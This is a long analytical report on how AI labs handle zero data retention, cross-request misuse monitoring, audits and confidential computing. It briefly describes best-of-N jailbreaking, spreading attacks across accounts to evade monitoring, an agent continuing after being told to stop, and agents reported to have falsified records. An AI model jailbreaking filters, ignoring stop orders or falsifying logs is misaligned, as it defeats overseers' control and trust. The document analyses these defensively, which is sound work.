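OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) also promises that the company's staff can't review a ZDR customer's prompts and answers. A customer approved for ZDR becomes responsible for making sure its own users follow OpenAI's rules. *What Zero Data Retention Actually Buys You*, by the consultancy Convective, points out that the promise about review covers only review by people, and that OpenAI's automated systems still process everything.

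If the software firm with the unreleased code editor had ZDR, OpenAI's servers would still decrypt its code, run the model on it and check it with classifiers. But OpenAI would not copy the code into its abuse logs or store the answer.

ZDR therefore limits later use. Staff can't search last month's prompts, a new policy can't release them for training, and a court or a thief can't obtain them from the provider. ZDR doesn't stop someone who controls the machine from copying the code while the model is working on it. It also may not stop the provider from recording a label or adding to a count before discarding the text. OpenAI excludes "customer content" from a ZDR customer's abuse logs, but the logs may still contain classifier labels, which OpenAI counts as metadata.

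Even so, ZDR would have helped Halden Pumps, the imaginary manufacturer with a secret merger, because its three revealing requests arrived on different days. By the time the lawyer asked about takeover rules, the provider would have discarded the question about pensions, and only someone who had planned ahead could have connected the requests.

Many features need to store data to work, and ZDR doesn't cover all of them. OpenAI lists 28 API endpoints, of which 13 qualify for ZDR. The other 15 may keep data even when a customer has ZDR switched on, and some features of the qualifying endpoints may too.

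| Feature or event | What OpenAI may keep despite ZDR | For how long |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt caching | Numbers computed from a prompt | Up to 24 hours |
| Jobs that run in the background | The answer | About 10 minutes |
| Spoken answers | Audio data | 1 hour |
| Saved conversations, uploaded files, fine-tuning, OpenAI's agents endpoint | Whatever the feature needs to store | Until the customer deletes it |
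| An image that a classifier flags as possible child sexual abuse | The image, for a person to review | No period given |

US law requires providers to report apparent child sexual abuse material, so customers cannot negotiate away the last exception. The others depend on how the customer's developers build their software. A developer who switches from ordinary requests to saved conversations creates a stored copy, perhaps without knowing that the company has paid for ZDR or why.

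Anthropic has similar exceptions. Its ZDR agreements don't cover beta products or several other services unless the customer negotiates for them. Anthropic keeps files uploaded through its Files API until the customer deletes them, and it may cache data for up to 24 hours when a customer requests answers in a fixed format.

### Why labs compare requests

A classifier that checks one request at a time can miss an attack split across several requests. The Next Web's *OpenAI previews Private Safety Processing to keep zero data retention* gives the example of requests that each look like ordinary research but together suggest an attempted cyberattack.

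The arithmetic favours whoever can see the whole series. Suppose one account in 100,000 belongs to an attacker, and an attacker is three times as likely as an honest user to ask each of a series of questions. If the questions are independent, then after *n* of them the odds that the account belongs to an attacker are

3ⁿ ÷ 99,999

| Questions seen | Chance that the account belongs to an attacker |
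|---|---|
| 1 | 0.003% |
| 5 | 0.2% |
| 10 | 37% |
| 12 | 84% |
| 15 | 99% |

No single question here would justify even a warning. Adding up the suspicion from each question only works if the questions are independent, and real questions aren't. A security researcher may ask fifteen suspicious questions in an afternoon as part of the job, so this kind of system will also flag honest people.

Other attacks rely on repetition. Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models* gives the example of "best-of-N" jailbreaking, in which an attacker sends hundreds of slight variations of a forbidden request in the hope that one gets through. A filter with a 99.5% chance of blocking each variation would still have a 92% chance of letting through at least one of 500, again assuming that they are independent. Software that could see all 500 together would easily recognise them as an attack.

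Stolen passwords and keys are a particular problem for businesses. A thief using an employee's credentials may send requests the employee could plausibly have sent, and the theft becomes visible only when the account's behaviour changes. Anthropic says it has seen such thefts from its enterprise customers. *Anthropic wants to catch rogue AI activity without retaining your data* (Pogorelec, 2026) describes an operation from Anthropic's September threat report that targeted roughly 50 organisations. An AI agent in that operation gave attack tasks to other agents and kept stolen credentials from one session to the next.

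The customer's own agents can also misbehave over time. OpenAI's example is an agent that keeps acting after its user has told it to stop. To detect this, a monitor must still have the instruction to stop when it examines the later actions.

None of this proves that a provider must keep the full text. In the example with the table, it could keep one number for each account, raise it after every suspicious question and delete the questions. Sanchit Vir Gogia, chief analyst at Greyhound Research, makes a similar distinction in CBINEWS's *OpenAI新增AI安全层，在不保留企业数据的前提下检测滥用* (2026), a Chinese trade report. Gogia says a system can't detect behaviour over time without storing something, but the labs differ over how much raw content they need besides the signals.

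A running score has weaknesses that stored text doesn't. An attacker can spread the questions over twenty accounts so that no account's score rises far. If the lab learns of a new method of attack, it can't search earlier requests for it. When a score is high because the user is a security researcher, nobody can reread the requests to see that the alarm was false.

These are good technical reasons to keep some text for a while, but they don't show how much text a lab needs or why 30 days is the right period. Neither lab's announcement includes a figure for how much misuse single-request checks miss. That figure would help a customer judge whether the extra monitoring is worth the exposure.

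### From Anthropic's 30-day rule to the new systems

Anthropic had been considering the change for some time before it told customers. An April 2, 2026 update to its *Frontier Safety Roadmap* says that staff had sent company leaders a finished internal report on how new retention policies could improve Anthropic's safeguards.

On June 9, Anthropic released Claude Mythos 5 to approved partners and Claude Fable 5 to everyone, and began keeping prompts and answers for both models for 30 days. The two share an underlying model, but Fable 5 has more safeguards, especially against misuse in biology and computer security. Anthropic applies the same retention rule to later models that it considers equally capable. By November 9, Anthropic's *Covered Models* also listed versions 5.1 and 5.2 of both.

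Consumers and most businesses noticed no difference, because Anthropic already stored their chats. The rule affected businesses with ZDR, whether they bought Claude from Anthropic or through Amazon, Google or Microsoft. They could keep ZDR for older models, but to use Fable 5 they had to turn on retention for at least part of their account. For example, a bank could let its programmers use Fable 5 in one workspace and keep its deal team on an older model in another.

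By default, no Anthropic employee can read the conversations the company keeps. A small group of approved reviewers may open a conversation in certain cases, such as when an automated system has flagged it for potential harm, and a tamper-proof log records each time they do. Anthropic deletes conversations after 30 days unless a system has flagged them or the law requires the company to keep them longer. Eligible customers can add their own encryption keys and receive logs of access to their data.

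OpenAI responded on August 19 by committing to keep offering ZDR for its most capable models. It also previewed Private Safety Processing (PSP), a system for running automated checks across many requests without OpenAI staff seeing the content. Axios contrasted OpenAI's policy with Anthropic's in its headline, *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* (2026).

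The contrast narrowed on September 1, when Anthropic announced Enterprise Frontier Safeguards (EFS), which lets customers keep the monitoring logs in their own cloud storage. More than 100 customers helped develop it, as did a group that includes the security chiefs of the largest US banks. Some of their objections to the 30-day rule were mainly about legal and contractual obligations, not fear of Anthropic as a competitor. When a bank adds a company that holds its data, it has to notify its customers and update contracts. Rules also restrict who may see certain material, such as privileged legal documents and drug-safety reports, and Anthropic's reviewers aren't among those permitted.

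Until EFS was ready, Anthropic let eligible customers use Fable 5 and 5.1 with ZDR, and it later added Fable 5.2. The offer covers customers' internal business applications, although some companies that build products on Claude may extend it to their own business customers. Anthropic describes the arrangement as temporary and may change or withdraw it, for example in response to misuse. Its usage policy and its classifiers for individual requests still apply.

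This exception somewhat weakens Anthropic's argument, because if the company can safely offer Fable 5 without stored logs for several months, the logs may be less essential than it suggested in June. Anthropic could reasonably answer that it chooses these customers and knows who they are. But one of its reasons for monitoring was that criminals steal enterprise customers' credentials, which can happen even to a reputable bank.

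Both new systems have since reached some customers. OpenAI began rolling out PSP to API customers in phases on September 22, according to Convective. PSP doesn't cover consumer ChatGPT plans, which never had ZDR. *Anthropic Expands Enterprise Safeguards for Detecting AI Misuse* (Kovacs, 2026) reported that EFS was in public beta by November 24. EFS works with Claude bought directly from Anthropic or through Amazon or Google, and Anthropic says support for Microsoft's Foundry is coming soon.

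### How PSP and EFS work

A bank might use an AI agent to look for security holes in its own payment software. This is legitimate, but from the outside it looks much like preparation for an attack. The text of the session is also extremely sensitive, since it describes flaws the bank hasn't fixed yet.

Under PSP, the bank must set up storage that it controls on Amazon's S3 or Microsoft's Azure. According to Convective's summary of OpenAI's technical guide, PSP saves a request when a classifier refers it or a sampling policy selects it. The system encrypts the prompt and the answer and writes them to the bank's storage, where they expire after 30 days. The bank must not set its storage to delete them sooner. OpenAI keeps an index of the records and their locations, but no copies of the records.

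Because of the sampling, the store can also contain ordinary requests. A company that signed up for zero retention may therefore hold as much as 30 days of its employees' encrypted AI conversations in a store that its own security rules have to cover.

EFS stores a customer's inputs and outputs in the customer's S3 or Google Cloud account, and Anthropic's software analyses "a rolling window of traffic". This suggests EFS stores more of the traffic than PSP, which saves only referred and sampled requests. According to Pogorelec, neither Anthropic nor its cloud partners keep a copy once the text reaches the customer's storage. Anthropic doesn't charge for EFS, but the cloud company bills the customer for storage and each time software reads or moves the data.

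With EFS, the bank can encrypt the stored text with its own keys, set access rules and log every use. With PSP, if the bank turns on customer-managed keys, OpenAI can't decrypt a record with its own key alone.

OpenAI's general service for customer-managed keys shows how such schemes usually work. OpenAI generates a key that encrypts the data, and the customer's own key service holds a master key that locks the first one. To read the data, OpenAI's software must ask the customer's service to unlock the data key. The customer must first set up permission for these requests, and OpenAI never needs to hold the master key. A suspicious customer could withdraw the permission, but monitoring would then stop, and the provider would presumably stop offering the model on those terms.

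Monitoring software can't analyze encrypted text, so stored records must be decrypted before it can examine them. Customer-held keys protect the records from employees who lack permission to use the keys and from a thief who copies only the storage, but not from the monitoring software, because the customer has agreed to give it access.

Who runs that software depends on how the bank buys its model. If it gets Claude through Amazon Bedrock or from Google, the cloud company runs the EFS safeguards and the data stays in its systems. As with any purchase through a reseller, this helps a bank that worries more about Anthropic than about the cloud company. If the bank buys directly from Anthropic, Anthropic runs the detection. OpenAI's automated systems handle detection in PSP, but its August announcement doesn't specify whose machines they run on.

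If PSP flags the bank's agent as potentially dangerous, OpenAI receives the alert's category and severity, but not the prompts or answers. The bank gets the full alert and can investigate using its own records.

EFS produces what Anthropic calls a Safety Case, which contains no prompts or responses either. The bank's security team can collect it from cloud storage or feed it into the software it already uses to track security warnings. Anthropic says the flags go directly to the customer, but its announcement doesn't make clear whether Anthropic also receives a label like the one OpenAI gets.

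An alert without content may not help the customer much. For example, OpenAI's interface for safety alerts, which may be separate from PSP, gives the time, the model, a request identifier and a type such as "potentially_unintended_data_transfer". OpenAI leaves the reason field empty for ZDR requests, so the customer has to find the request in its own records to work out what went wrong, and may never find out if it kept none.

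Gogia describes this as moving the burden of investigation from the provider to the customer. Help Net Security's *Anthropic’s Enterprise Frontier Safeguards lets your Claude logs stay in your cloud* makes the same point about EFS: a regulated firm's security chief now has to find staff to review the alerts. A large bank already employs people for this, but a 40-person biotech company might not, and it could be tempted to let the provider's staff review them after all.

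A provider can learn something about a customer even from alerts that contain no content. If a drug company's account produces 80 alerts about work on viruses in one month after producing none for a year, anyone who sees the totals can guess that the company has started a new project. The provider would still learn much less than it would from reading the prompts.

**Appeals.** OpenAI decides from its limited signal whether to act against a customer. If it blocked the bank's agent, the bank could appeal and choose to share material showing that the work was legitimate. That material would describe unpatched holes in the bank's payment system. A drug company in the same position might have to show unpublished research to an AI lab with its own interest in biology. The customer decides what to reveal, but it has to weigh secrecy against access to the model.

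### When software links the pieces

Monitoring across requests creates a technical problem for customers who fear misuse of their data. Software that can recognize a cyberattack from ten questions that each look harmless could, with different instructions, infer Halden's merger from three routine ones. ZDR made this kind of linking difficult because the provider did not keep the requests.

PSP and EFS restore some of the ability, with restrictions. Halden, its bank and its law firm would each keep their records in separate storage, under separate keys. Both labs say that dangerous activity can be spread over several accounts, and Anthropic wants to correlate data "across time and accounts", but those accounts could all belong to one company. The software can detect the use of a stolen password from one customer's records alone. To detect an attacker who has spread a job over several companies'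 accounts, it would have to combine information from all of them, and the customers would want to know what it combined.

Pogorelec reports that Anthropic won't use content from EFS to train models or classifiers, a clearer ban than the one in its commercial terms.

### The providers' reserved powers

In August, OpenAI publicly committed to continuing to offer ZDR. But as of November 2026, its terms let it make a model ineligible for ZDR for a particular customer after notifying that customer in writing. It can then apply one of two arrangements.

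Under "Private Retention with Private Safety Processing", which OpenAI used to call Eyes Off, the company keeps the customer's content in encrypted abuse logs on infrastructure it manages. OpenAI's guide doesn't limit this retention to customers suspected of wrongdoing. No person reviews the content unless the law requires it. The guide itself doesn't specify whose keys encrypt the logs, and it refers customers to an appendix of the PSP white paper for more information.

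The second arrangement, "Safety Retention", lets OpenAI keep any customer content that its classifiers flag as a possible violation and have staff review it. OpenAI may use this arrangement only if "reasonably necessary to investigate or prevent severe risk activity". Unflagged content remains under the customer's usual retention terms.

The test for imposing Safety Retention is strict, but the rule for what staff may then read is looser. Reviewers can open anything flagged as a possible breach of OpenAI's usage policies or the customer's agreement, whether or not it involves a severe risk. That agreement can contain commercial restrictions as well as safety rules. Read literally, the rule would let staff read a prompt that a classifier had flagged for breaking a commercial restriction, even if OpenAI was investigating the customer over a cyberattack.

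There are good reasons for both powers. A lab that could never look at the traffic of a customer involved in a serious attack would be negligent, and advance notice gives an honest customer a chance to stop sending secrets. But OpenAI doesn't state how much notice it will give, so a business with enough bargaining power could ask for a minimum notice period in its signed order form. It could also ask for a promise that reviewers will open only content related to the severe risk.

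Anthropic's equivalent powers are less detailed. It can add models to its covered list, which ends ordinary ZDR for them, and it can withdraw the temporary option. When Anthropic announced EFS, customer-owned storage, customer-managed keys and fully automated review were separate options that a customer had to turn on. Anthropic's staff might still review flagged conversations from a company that turned on only the first two.

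An industry group quoted in the announcement said that its members had helped define "under what conditions a human is ever permitted to look". This implies that such conditions exist, but Pogorelec reports that nobody at Anthropic or the cloud companies can review the content. A customer should ask Anthropic to put any conditions in writing.

### What each option leaves to trust

| Option | Where the text is after the answer | Who or what can read it there | What the customer takes on trust |
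|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary ZDR, including Anthropic's temporary offer | Nowhere, apart from the exceptions | Nobody | The provider really discards the text and doesn't extract anything useful first |
| Anthropic's 30-day retention | With Anthropic or the cloud company | Monitoring software, and approved reviewers in cases such as a flag | Reviewers use what they read only for safety, and deletion works |
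| ZDR with PSP | The customer's storage, for flagged and sampled requests | OpenAI's monitoring software | The software reports only a category and severity |
| Private Retention with PSP | OpenAI's storage | Monitoring software, and staff if the law requires it | The same, and staff can't get around the encryption |
| Safety Retention | OpenAI's storage, for flagged requests | Monitoring software and human reviewers | Classifiers flag only what they should, and reviewers don't pass on what they learn |
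| EFS with all three options | The customer's storage | Monitoring software run by Anthropic or the cloud company | The software keeps no copy and serves only safety |

For a company that fears its provider as a competitor, the most important difference between these arrangements is whether the provider's staff can read flagged text. Anthropic's access log would record that a reviewer had opened a drug company's prompts, but not what the reviewer did with the knowledge.

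Ordinary ZDR retains the least data, which also makes it hard to verify. A customer can't inspect text that no longer exists, or prove that a provider kept a secret copy. PSP and EFS store more but can be easier to check, because the customer has the records and, if it controls the keys, can see when somebody uses them. If the monitoring software suddenly decrypted ten times as many records as usual, the customer could ask why.

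But seeing that the software read a record doesn't reveal what it did next. Gogia thinks PSP's design is entirely workable and that the difficulty is verification. Sai Deep Tetali, who leads the OpenAI team that builds privacy systems, lists unsolved problems in the conference talk *Improving Safety with Privacy*, including "trust boundaries, operational tradeoffs, appeals, incidents, and software updates". Updates, for example, make verification difficult. A bank might satisfy itself in October that the monitoring software sends out only a category and a severity, and in November the provider could replace the software to catch a new kind of attack. The bank would then have to check the new version from the beginning, even though its own storage and keys hadn't changed.

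## How a provider's promises can be checked

In November 2026, customers of several smaller AI providers learned that the providers had sometimes kept data despite promising zero data retention (ZDR). Kang (2026), in *Formally Verified ZDR AI Inference*, recounts that the security firm Dragos found evidence of privacy failures at several companies that run models for others, some involving requests marked for ZDR. OpenRouter, which passes requests on to many providers, then removed 125 services from its ZDR-eligible list. The software company Notion disclosed that Fireworks AI had kept data despite a contract that forbade it. MiniMax, a Chinese lab, admitted that its security system had saved links from prompts and opened them later.

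These incidents show that a provider can break a retention promise, perhaps by accident, without its customers noticing. The incidents involved keeping data, not using it to compete with customers, and Kang doesn't connect OpenAI or Anthropic with any of them.

Customers can get better assurance than a promise in several ways. The table lists them from weakest to strongest.

| Method | What it tests | Who tests, and who pays | Misuse that could escape |
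|---|---|---|---|
| Information barriers | Whether the right people have access | The provider does both | Anything permitted staff learn, and decisions from the top |
| SOC 2 or ISO 27001 | Whether security controls exist and work | An outside auditor, paid by the provider | Authorised access put to the wrong use |
| Data-use audit | Where customers' data went | An outside auditor, paid by the provider, its customers or both | Ideas that people remember |
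| Confidential computing | Which software handled the data | The customer's software, relying on the chip maker; the provider usually buys the hardware | Whatever the approved software sends out, and tampering with the hardware |
| Running a model oneself | Nothing at the provider | The customer pays for everything | Questions that staff still send to a lab |

### Information barriers

An information barrier keeps one part of a company from seeing another part's information. An AI lab would need to separate at least its safety reviewers, who sometimes read customers' text, from the researchers who train models and the product staff who decide what to sell.

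The labs already have parts of an information barrier. Anthropic limits who may open a stored conversation and logs each time they do, and OpenAI's internal data agent can query only the tables that the employee using it may see. These controls cover access to records, but a full barrier would also cover what people do after reading them. For example, a lab could bar a reviewer who had read a drug company's prompts from joining the lab's own drug-discovery team for a year.

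Banks have had to solve a similar problem, because one department may be arranging a secret merger while another trades shares. Section 15(g) of the US Securities Exchange Act requires brokers and dealers to maintain and enforce written policies reasonably designed to prevent the misuse of material non-public information. A bank advising Halden Pumps, the imaginary manufacturer, would typically keep its deal team away from its traders and put the target on a confidential watch list. Compliance staff would check trades against that list. If the bank had to tell a trader about the deal, compliance staff would record the date and stop that person from trading the target's shares.

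A bank can break this rule by having weak controls. In 2012 Goldman Sachs paid $22 million to settle charges over weekly meetings where its research analysts shared trading ideas with its traders. The US Securities and Exchange Commission charged the bank with having inadequate policies, and didn't have to prove that anyone had traded on a secret.

That duty doesn't apply to AI labs, but a lab could keep a similar watch list. Before starting work on a logistics tool, it could list its freight customers, including Calder Freight, the imaginary shipping broker. It would then block the tool's designers from those customers' data, including usage tables, and record which designers had already seen it. The same limits would have to apply to the designers' AI agents and to the notes those agents had saved.

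This would work less well at a lab than at a bank, because a bank's compliance staff can compare the watch list with a complete record of trades, whereas nobody keeps a complete record of where product ideas came from. Someone also has to oversee both sides of the barrier, and a chief executive in charge of both safety and products could use what they learned from one in the other. A company that decided to exploit its customers' data could also change its own rules.

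### SOC 2 and ISO 27001

An outside auditor removes part of that problem. The credentials business customers most often ask for, SOC 2 and ISO 27001, test less than many customers assume.

A SOC 2 report is an accounting firm's opinion on a company's controls, written under standards set by the AICPA, the professional body for US accountants. The company describes its own system. The report must cover security, and the company chooses whether it also covers availability, processing integrity, confidentiality or privacy. For a Type 1 report, the auditor assesses whether the controls were well designed on a particular date. For a Type 2 report, the auditor also tests whether they worked over a period, often six months or a year. For example, the auditor might pick 25 employees who left during that period and check that each one promptly lost access to customers' data.

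ISO 27001 is an international standard for managing information security. It requires a company to identify its risks, choose controls to deal with them, check that the controls work and fix any that don't. A certification body examines this process, returns for a shorter check each year and repeats the full examination every three years.

OpenAI's *Security & privacy* page lists a SOC 2 Type 2 examination of its API and business versions of ChatGPT, which covers security, availability, confidentiality and privacy, but not processing integrity. It also lists an ISO 27001 certificate for the API, ChatGPT Enterprise and ChatGPT Edu. The examination and certificate are useful evidence that OpenAI protects customers' data from outsiders and careless employees.

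An audit of access controls may not show whether a provider used customers' data to develop a product. Suppose Calder's provider lets its product planners read summaries of freight customers' requests. An auditor could confirm that the right manager approved each planner's access, that the system logged every visit, and that planners who left the company lost access. The provider would receive a clean report even though its planners could still use the summaries to design a rival to Calder.

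SOC 2's rule that a company should use information only for its stated purposes is in the privacy criteria, which cover personal information. The rule therefore doesn't cover confidential business data such as Calder's figures for port delays. Those figures fall under the confidentiality criteria, which deal mainly with identifying, protecting and disposing of confidential information.

Another limitation is that a report on the systems that serve customers may not cover the separate computers on which researchers train models. OpenAI also has a certificate under ISO 42001, a standard for managing AI, and this certificate covers its models as well as its products. But that standard, too, concerns a company's management processes, and an auditor doesn't have to trace every file in a training set to award the certificate.

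A provider could add a control that keeps business data out of training and ask its SOC 2 auditor to test it. Customers should ask for the full SOC 2 report, which lists each control and describes the tests, rather than rely on a badge on the provider's website.

Some certificates may also be worthless. In March 2026 an anonymous group accused Delve, a start-up that automates compliance work, of producing fake evidence and writing conclusions that audit firms then rubber-stamped (DeepDelver (2026), in *Delve*). According to the blog Cyber Matters, 493 of 494 leaked SOC 2 reports were essentially the same document, down to the grammatical errors, and all 259 of the Type 2 reports claimed that the company had no security incidents. A shared template could explain much of the repeated wording. But the group also alleged that conclusions were written before a client had described its system,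 which a template would not explain. IANS's *Delve Allegations Expose Weak Points in Modern Compliance* (2026) warns that companies that relied on flawed certificates could face legal liability themselves.

The allegations illustrate the risk of letting a company pay for its own audit and shop around for an easy one, but they don't show that large labs' audits are defective.

In October 2026 the AICPA and the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company announced a certification that they call the first comprehensive independent review of business risk from AI systems and agents (Bramwell (2026), in *AICPA, AIUC Team on AI Assurance Certification*). A customer worried about a provider that competes with it should ask whether the review covers the role of usage data in training and product decisions.

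### An audit of data use

An audit designed for this conflict would instead examine what happened to the customer's data after the provider received it. An auditor would need four kinds of evidence to establish this for Calder.

**Data lineage** is a record of every copy of a dataset and everything made from it. Calder's corrections might pass from a log into a de-identified sample, then into a set of summaries, then into a test set. The auditor could trace the corrections forward through these stages, but the record would not show copies an employee had made by hand. So the auditor should also work backwards from the provider's logistics tool. If the tool's test set contained 300 questions about port delays, the team would have to show where each one came from.

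**Access logs** show which people and agents opened the data, and when. Auditors would have reason to question a planner who ran 40 queries about freight customers in the month before proposing the tool. The logs need to be inaccessible to the teams and agents being audited, since METR found that OpenAI's agents had falsified parts of some records in July.

**Training manifests** list every file used to train a model. Each entry should include a hash, a short fingerprint computed from the file that changes if anyone alters a single character. The auditor can recompute the hashes to confirm that the files match the list, then search the files for samples of customers' text. To catch files missing from the list, the auditor can compare it with the training computers' records. If the listed files contain 20 trillion tokens but the model processed 20.4 trillion distinct ones, the provider has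 to explain the other 0.4 trillion.

**Deletion checks** test whether expired data has really gone. The auditor chooses records that the provider should have deleted and looks for them in its storage and backups. If a fraction *f* of deletions fail, independently of one another, the chance that a random sample of *n* records misses every failure is

(1 − *f*)ⁿ

| Share of deletions that fail | Records sampled | Chance of finding no failure |
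|---|---|---|
| 1% | 300 | 5% |
| 0.1% | 300 | 74% |
| 0.1% | 3,000 | 5% |
| 0.0001% | 3,000 | 99.7% |

A few thousand checks would therefore expose careless deletion. But as the last row shows, they would almost certainly miss one customer's files that an employee had deliberately kept, so the auditor should also search for stored data that the lineage records don't account for.

An audit like this could have answered much of what Tristan Buckmaster asked OpenAI about his Codex sessions. It would probably miss a reworded argument, and it could not detect an idea that a planner remembered from a chart.

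Anthropic has let the Imperial College London specialists examine sensitive material, and OpenAI has done the same with METR. Neither review checked whether customers' data had influenced a training set or a product, but both suggest that confidentiality need not prevent a review of that question.

Payment is harder to arrange. If the lab chooses and pays the auditor, the audit has the same weakness as a SOC 2 audit. Instead, a group of customers, such as the banks that helped design Anthropic's new safeguards, could choose the auditor, and the lab could contribute a fixed fee. The auditor could then report its findings to every customer without revealing the lab's training data. The lab would have to agree to this arrangement, because its standard contract gives customers no right to demand one.

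### How confidential computing works

Audits look for misuse after the fact. Confidential computing is meant to stop the provider's staff from reading a prompt at all, even while the model is processing it. Asad and Grunseid (2026), in *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs*, describe the current hardware. If Halden sent its merger questions to a provider that used it, the process would go roughly like this:

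1. The provider loads the model into a confidential virtual machine, a sealed-off computer within a computer. The processor encrypts that machine's memory with keys that the surrounding system never holds. Recent Nvidia chips extend the protection to the GPUs, which do most of the model's calculations, and to the links between them.
2. As the software starts, the processor takes a "measurement" of it, which is a hash of the code.
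3. The processor signs the measurement with a key built into the hardware. This signed statement is the attestation. Halden's software checks the signature against the chip maker's certificate and the measurement against a list of versions it accepts.
4. If both match, Halden's software opens an encrypted connection that ends inside the sealed-off machine. The prompt becomes readable only there, and the answer leaves encrypted.

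Halden can use the same check to control access to stored files by leaving their key with a separate service that gives it only to machines that pass attestation. Confidential AI's *Attestation-gated Key Release for Confidential Computing Workloads* describes such a scheme for keys that several machines must share and that must survive a restart.

In principle, a provider could process a prompt without decrypting it by using homomorphic encryption, which allows calculations on encrypted data. The technique is far too slow for ordinary use. *OpenPcc* (2026) cites a system that produces about 0.2 tokens per second, so a 500-token answer would take over 40 minutes.

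### Availability and cost

*Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) reports that in September 2026 none of AWS, Anthropic, Google and OpenAI offered confidential computing through its standard service for calling models. Google and AWS rent out protected machines, but customers can't require the model services to run on them. Ansari blames the providers' product decisions more than any lack of technology.

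Smaller companies do offer encrypted inference. On September 16, Cohere, a Canadian lab, added it at no extra charge to Model Vault, which gives each customer a dedicated copy of Cohere's models. *Cohere's Model Vault now encrypts AI inference* (Kerner, 2026) quotes a Cohere director as saying that nobody, including Cohere and the cloud company, can see customers' data. Cohere also plans to publish the software that runs the models so that outsiders can check it for hidden logging. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026) lists several other providers, including Tinfoil, Venice and NEAR AI Cloud, as well as a preview version on Microsoft's Azure and a design paper by Anthropic.

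The large labs have shown some interest in the idea. Tetali of OpenAI argues that technologies such as confidential computing and attestation give stronger guarantees than policy alone, and that these guarantees can be audited.

Cost probably isn't the main obstacle, although estimates vary widely.

| Study | Hardware | Measured cost |
|---|---|---|
| Chrapek, Copik and Mettaz (2025), in *Confidential LLM Inference* | Nvidia H100 | 4–8% less output |
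| Wang, Waqas and Smith (2026), in *Benchmarking Confidential GPU Inference on NVIDIA H100 under Intel TDX* | One Nvidia H100 | 15–17% less output; answers took 21–27% longer |
| Asad and Grunseid | Nvidia B200, well configured | 1–3% less output |
| Asad and Grunseid | Nvidia B200, standard software | 30–40% less output |

Much of the slowdown comes from encrypting the many small instructions that the main processor sends to the GPU. Software that bundles these instructions avoids most of the delay, which explains the large difference between the last two rows. Asad and Grunseid work for a company that sells confidential computing, so they have a reason to emphasise the lower figure, but they also published the higher one. Wang and colleagues, who work at Mozilla, advise companies using a single H100 to plan for 15% to 25% extra capacity.

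### What attestation leaves open

An attestation identifies the software that is running but doesn't show that it is harmless. As Kang points out, an approved program could return the right answer and also write the prompt to a log outside the protected machine. The attestation would still be valid, because the customer had approved the program with the logging instruction in it.

To rule out misuse of customer data, someone has to read the provider's code, which the provider may not want to publish. *Attestable Audit* (Imamura, 2026) proposes running automated checks on the secret code inside a protected machine, which then signs the results. The customer would learn that the code had passed without seeing the code itself. The prototype ran a program that looks for common security mistakes in Python code. Such a program wouldn't necessarily flag code that counts customers' questions about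 freight.

The measurement can also be incomplete. Before Meta launched a system that uses protected machines to summarise WhatsApp messages, it hired the security firm Trail of Bits to examine the design. The firm's *What we learned about TEE security from auditing WhatsApp's Private Inference* (2026) reports 28 problems, eight of them severe. In one, the system read some of its settings after the processor had taken the measurement. A malicious employee at Meta could have used those settings to load code that recorded every message, and users' phones would still have accepted the attestation.

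Attestations also carried no proof of when the machine had made them. An attacker who broke into one protected machine once could have copied its attestation and keys, then used them on a fake server indefinitely. Before launch, Meta fixed 16 of the problems fully and four partly, and left eight minor ones unfixed. It is encouraging that Meta paid for the audit and published it, but Trail of Bits expects other companies to make the same kinds of errors.

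Kang and colleagues found similar weaknesses when they examined six AI services that used protected hardware. In some cases the checks could pass even if the service was running a model the customer had not approved. Some providers also keep their own access to the machines. In a May 2026 review, *Is private inference real yet?*, amiller failed one service because its operator could log in remotely. Kang reports that Phala, which runs protected AI services, disclosed in November that an attacker had been able to read requests even though the hardware worked as designed.

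The timing of the check also matters, because a provider could pass it once and then send later requests elsewhere. NVIDIA describes attestation as typically a one-time step at startup. Cohere says every answer comes with an attestation report, but Kerner found it unclear whether the system repeats the verification for each request.

Researchers led by Muhammad Usama Sardar at TU Dresden have shown that a customer's software can verify a genuine protected machine and still send its data to a different one, because the attestation establishes what software is running but not where it is running (SC Media's *Confidential computing’s remote attestation protocol may have fundamental flaw* (2026)). They tested seven ways of tying an attestation to a connection, and none prevented this attack.

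Mathematical proof could eventually reduce how much customers have to trust code reviewers. Kang's team has proved that one program for running a small Llama model can't create or change files and can send its output only through one private channel. The proof covers every possible run of the program, which testing can't do. But the team's other system handles a model with only 0.6 billion parameters, and the programs that serve the largest models are far more complicated. Customers would also have to agree on what to prove. A program allowed to send out safety alerts or usage totals could be proved to follow its rules and still give the provider useful information.

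### Attacks on the hardware

Researchers have repeatedly broken the hardware protection. In October 2025, a team from Purdue University and Georgia Tech disclosed TEE.fail, an attack that uses a small device placed between a processor and its memory. SecurityWeek reports that it can extract secret keys from Intel and AMD systems, including keys that let an attacker fake the protection on Nvidia's GPUs. DDRop, disclosed in September 2026, uses a device that discards some changes to memory, so the computer keeps using old data. De Meulemeester, Gloor and colleagues (2026) report in *DDRop* that the attack can also forge attestations on Intel's system and that the device can be installed in minutes.

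Two more attacks on AMD's protection, Mior and Skyfall, followed in November. Both let a dishonest cloud operator steal secrets from protected machines, and Mior can also forge attestations (The Hacker News' *New Mior and Skyfall Attacks Let Rogue Cloud Hosts Steal Secrets* (2026)).

After TEE.fail, AMD's *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) said the company wouldn't issue a fix because its product isn't designed to resist physical attacks. Intel (2025) took the same position. The security expert Bruce Schneier objected in *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves* (2025) that physical access is "exactly the threat model secure enclaves are supposed to secure against." He has a point, since a customer who distrusts its provider is worried about people who may control the building where the servers are kept.

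How much this weakens the protection depends on who owns the machines. If a lab rents them from a cloud company, the lab's employees would need that company's help to attach a device to a server. A lab with its own data centres could do it alone. Either way, someone would have to tamper with hardware deliberately, and probably recruit others to help. That is much harder to excuse than a database query, and more likely to be discovered. Confidential computing can therefore deter a provider, even though a determined one could defeat it.

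### Running a model on one's own machines

A customer can avoid most of these problems by downloading an open-weight model and running it on its own computers. The model's maker then receives no prompts, answers or usage data. Some large companies do this for their most sensitive work. Kerner cites reports that Nvidia has sent such work to its own models since Anthropic changed its retention policy, and that Booz Allen Hamilton, a consultancy, has barred Anthropic's models from its proprietary cybersecurity work.

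Forlini writes that companies running open models may miss the most advanced abilities in areas such as coding and financial analysis, though any loss depends on the task. On Bridgewater's document-sorting tests, an open-weight model trained on the hedge fund's own examples did better than the leading commercial models. Open models may not do as well when asked for help with a difficult bug in unfamiliar code.

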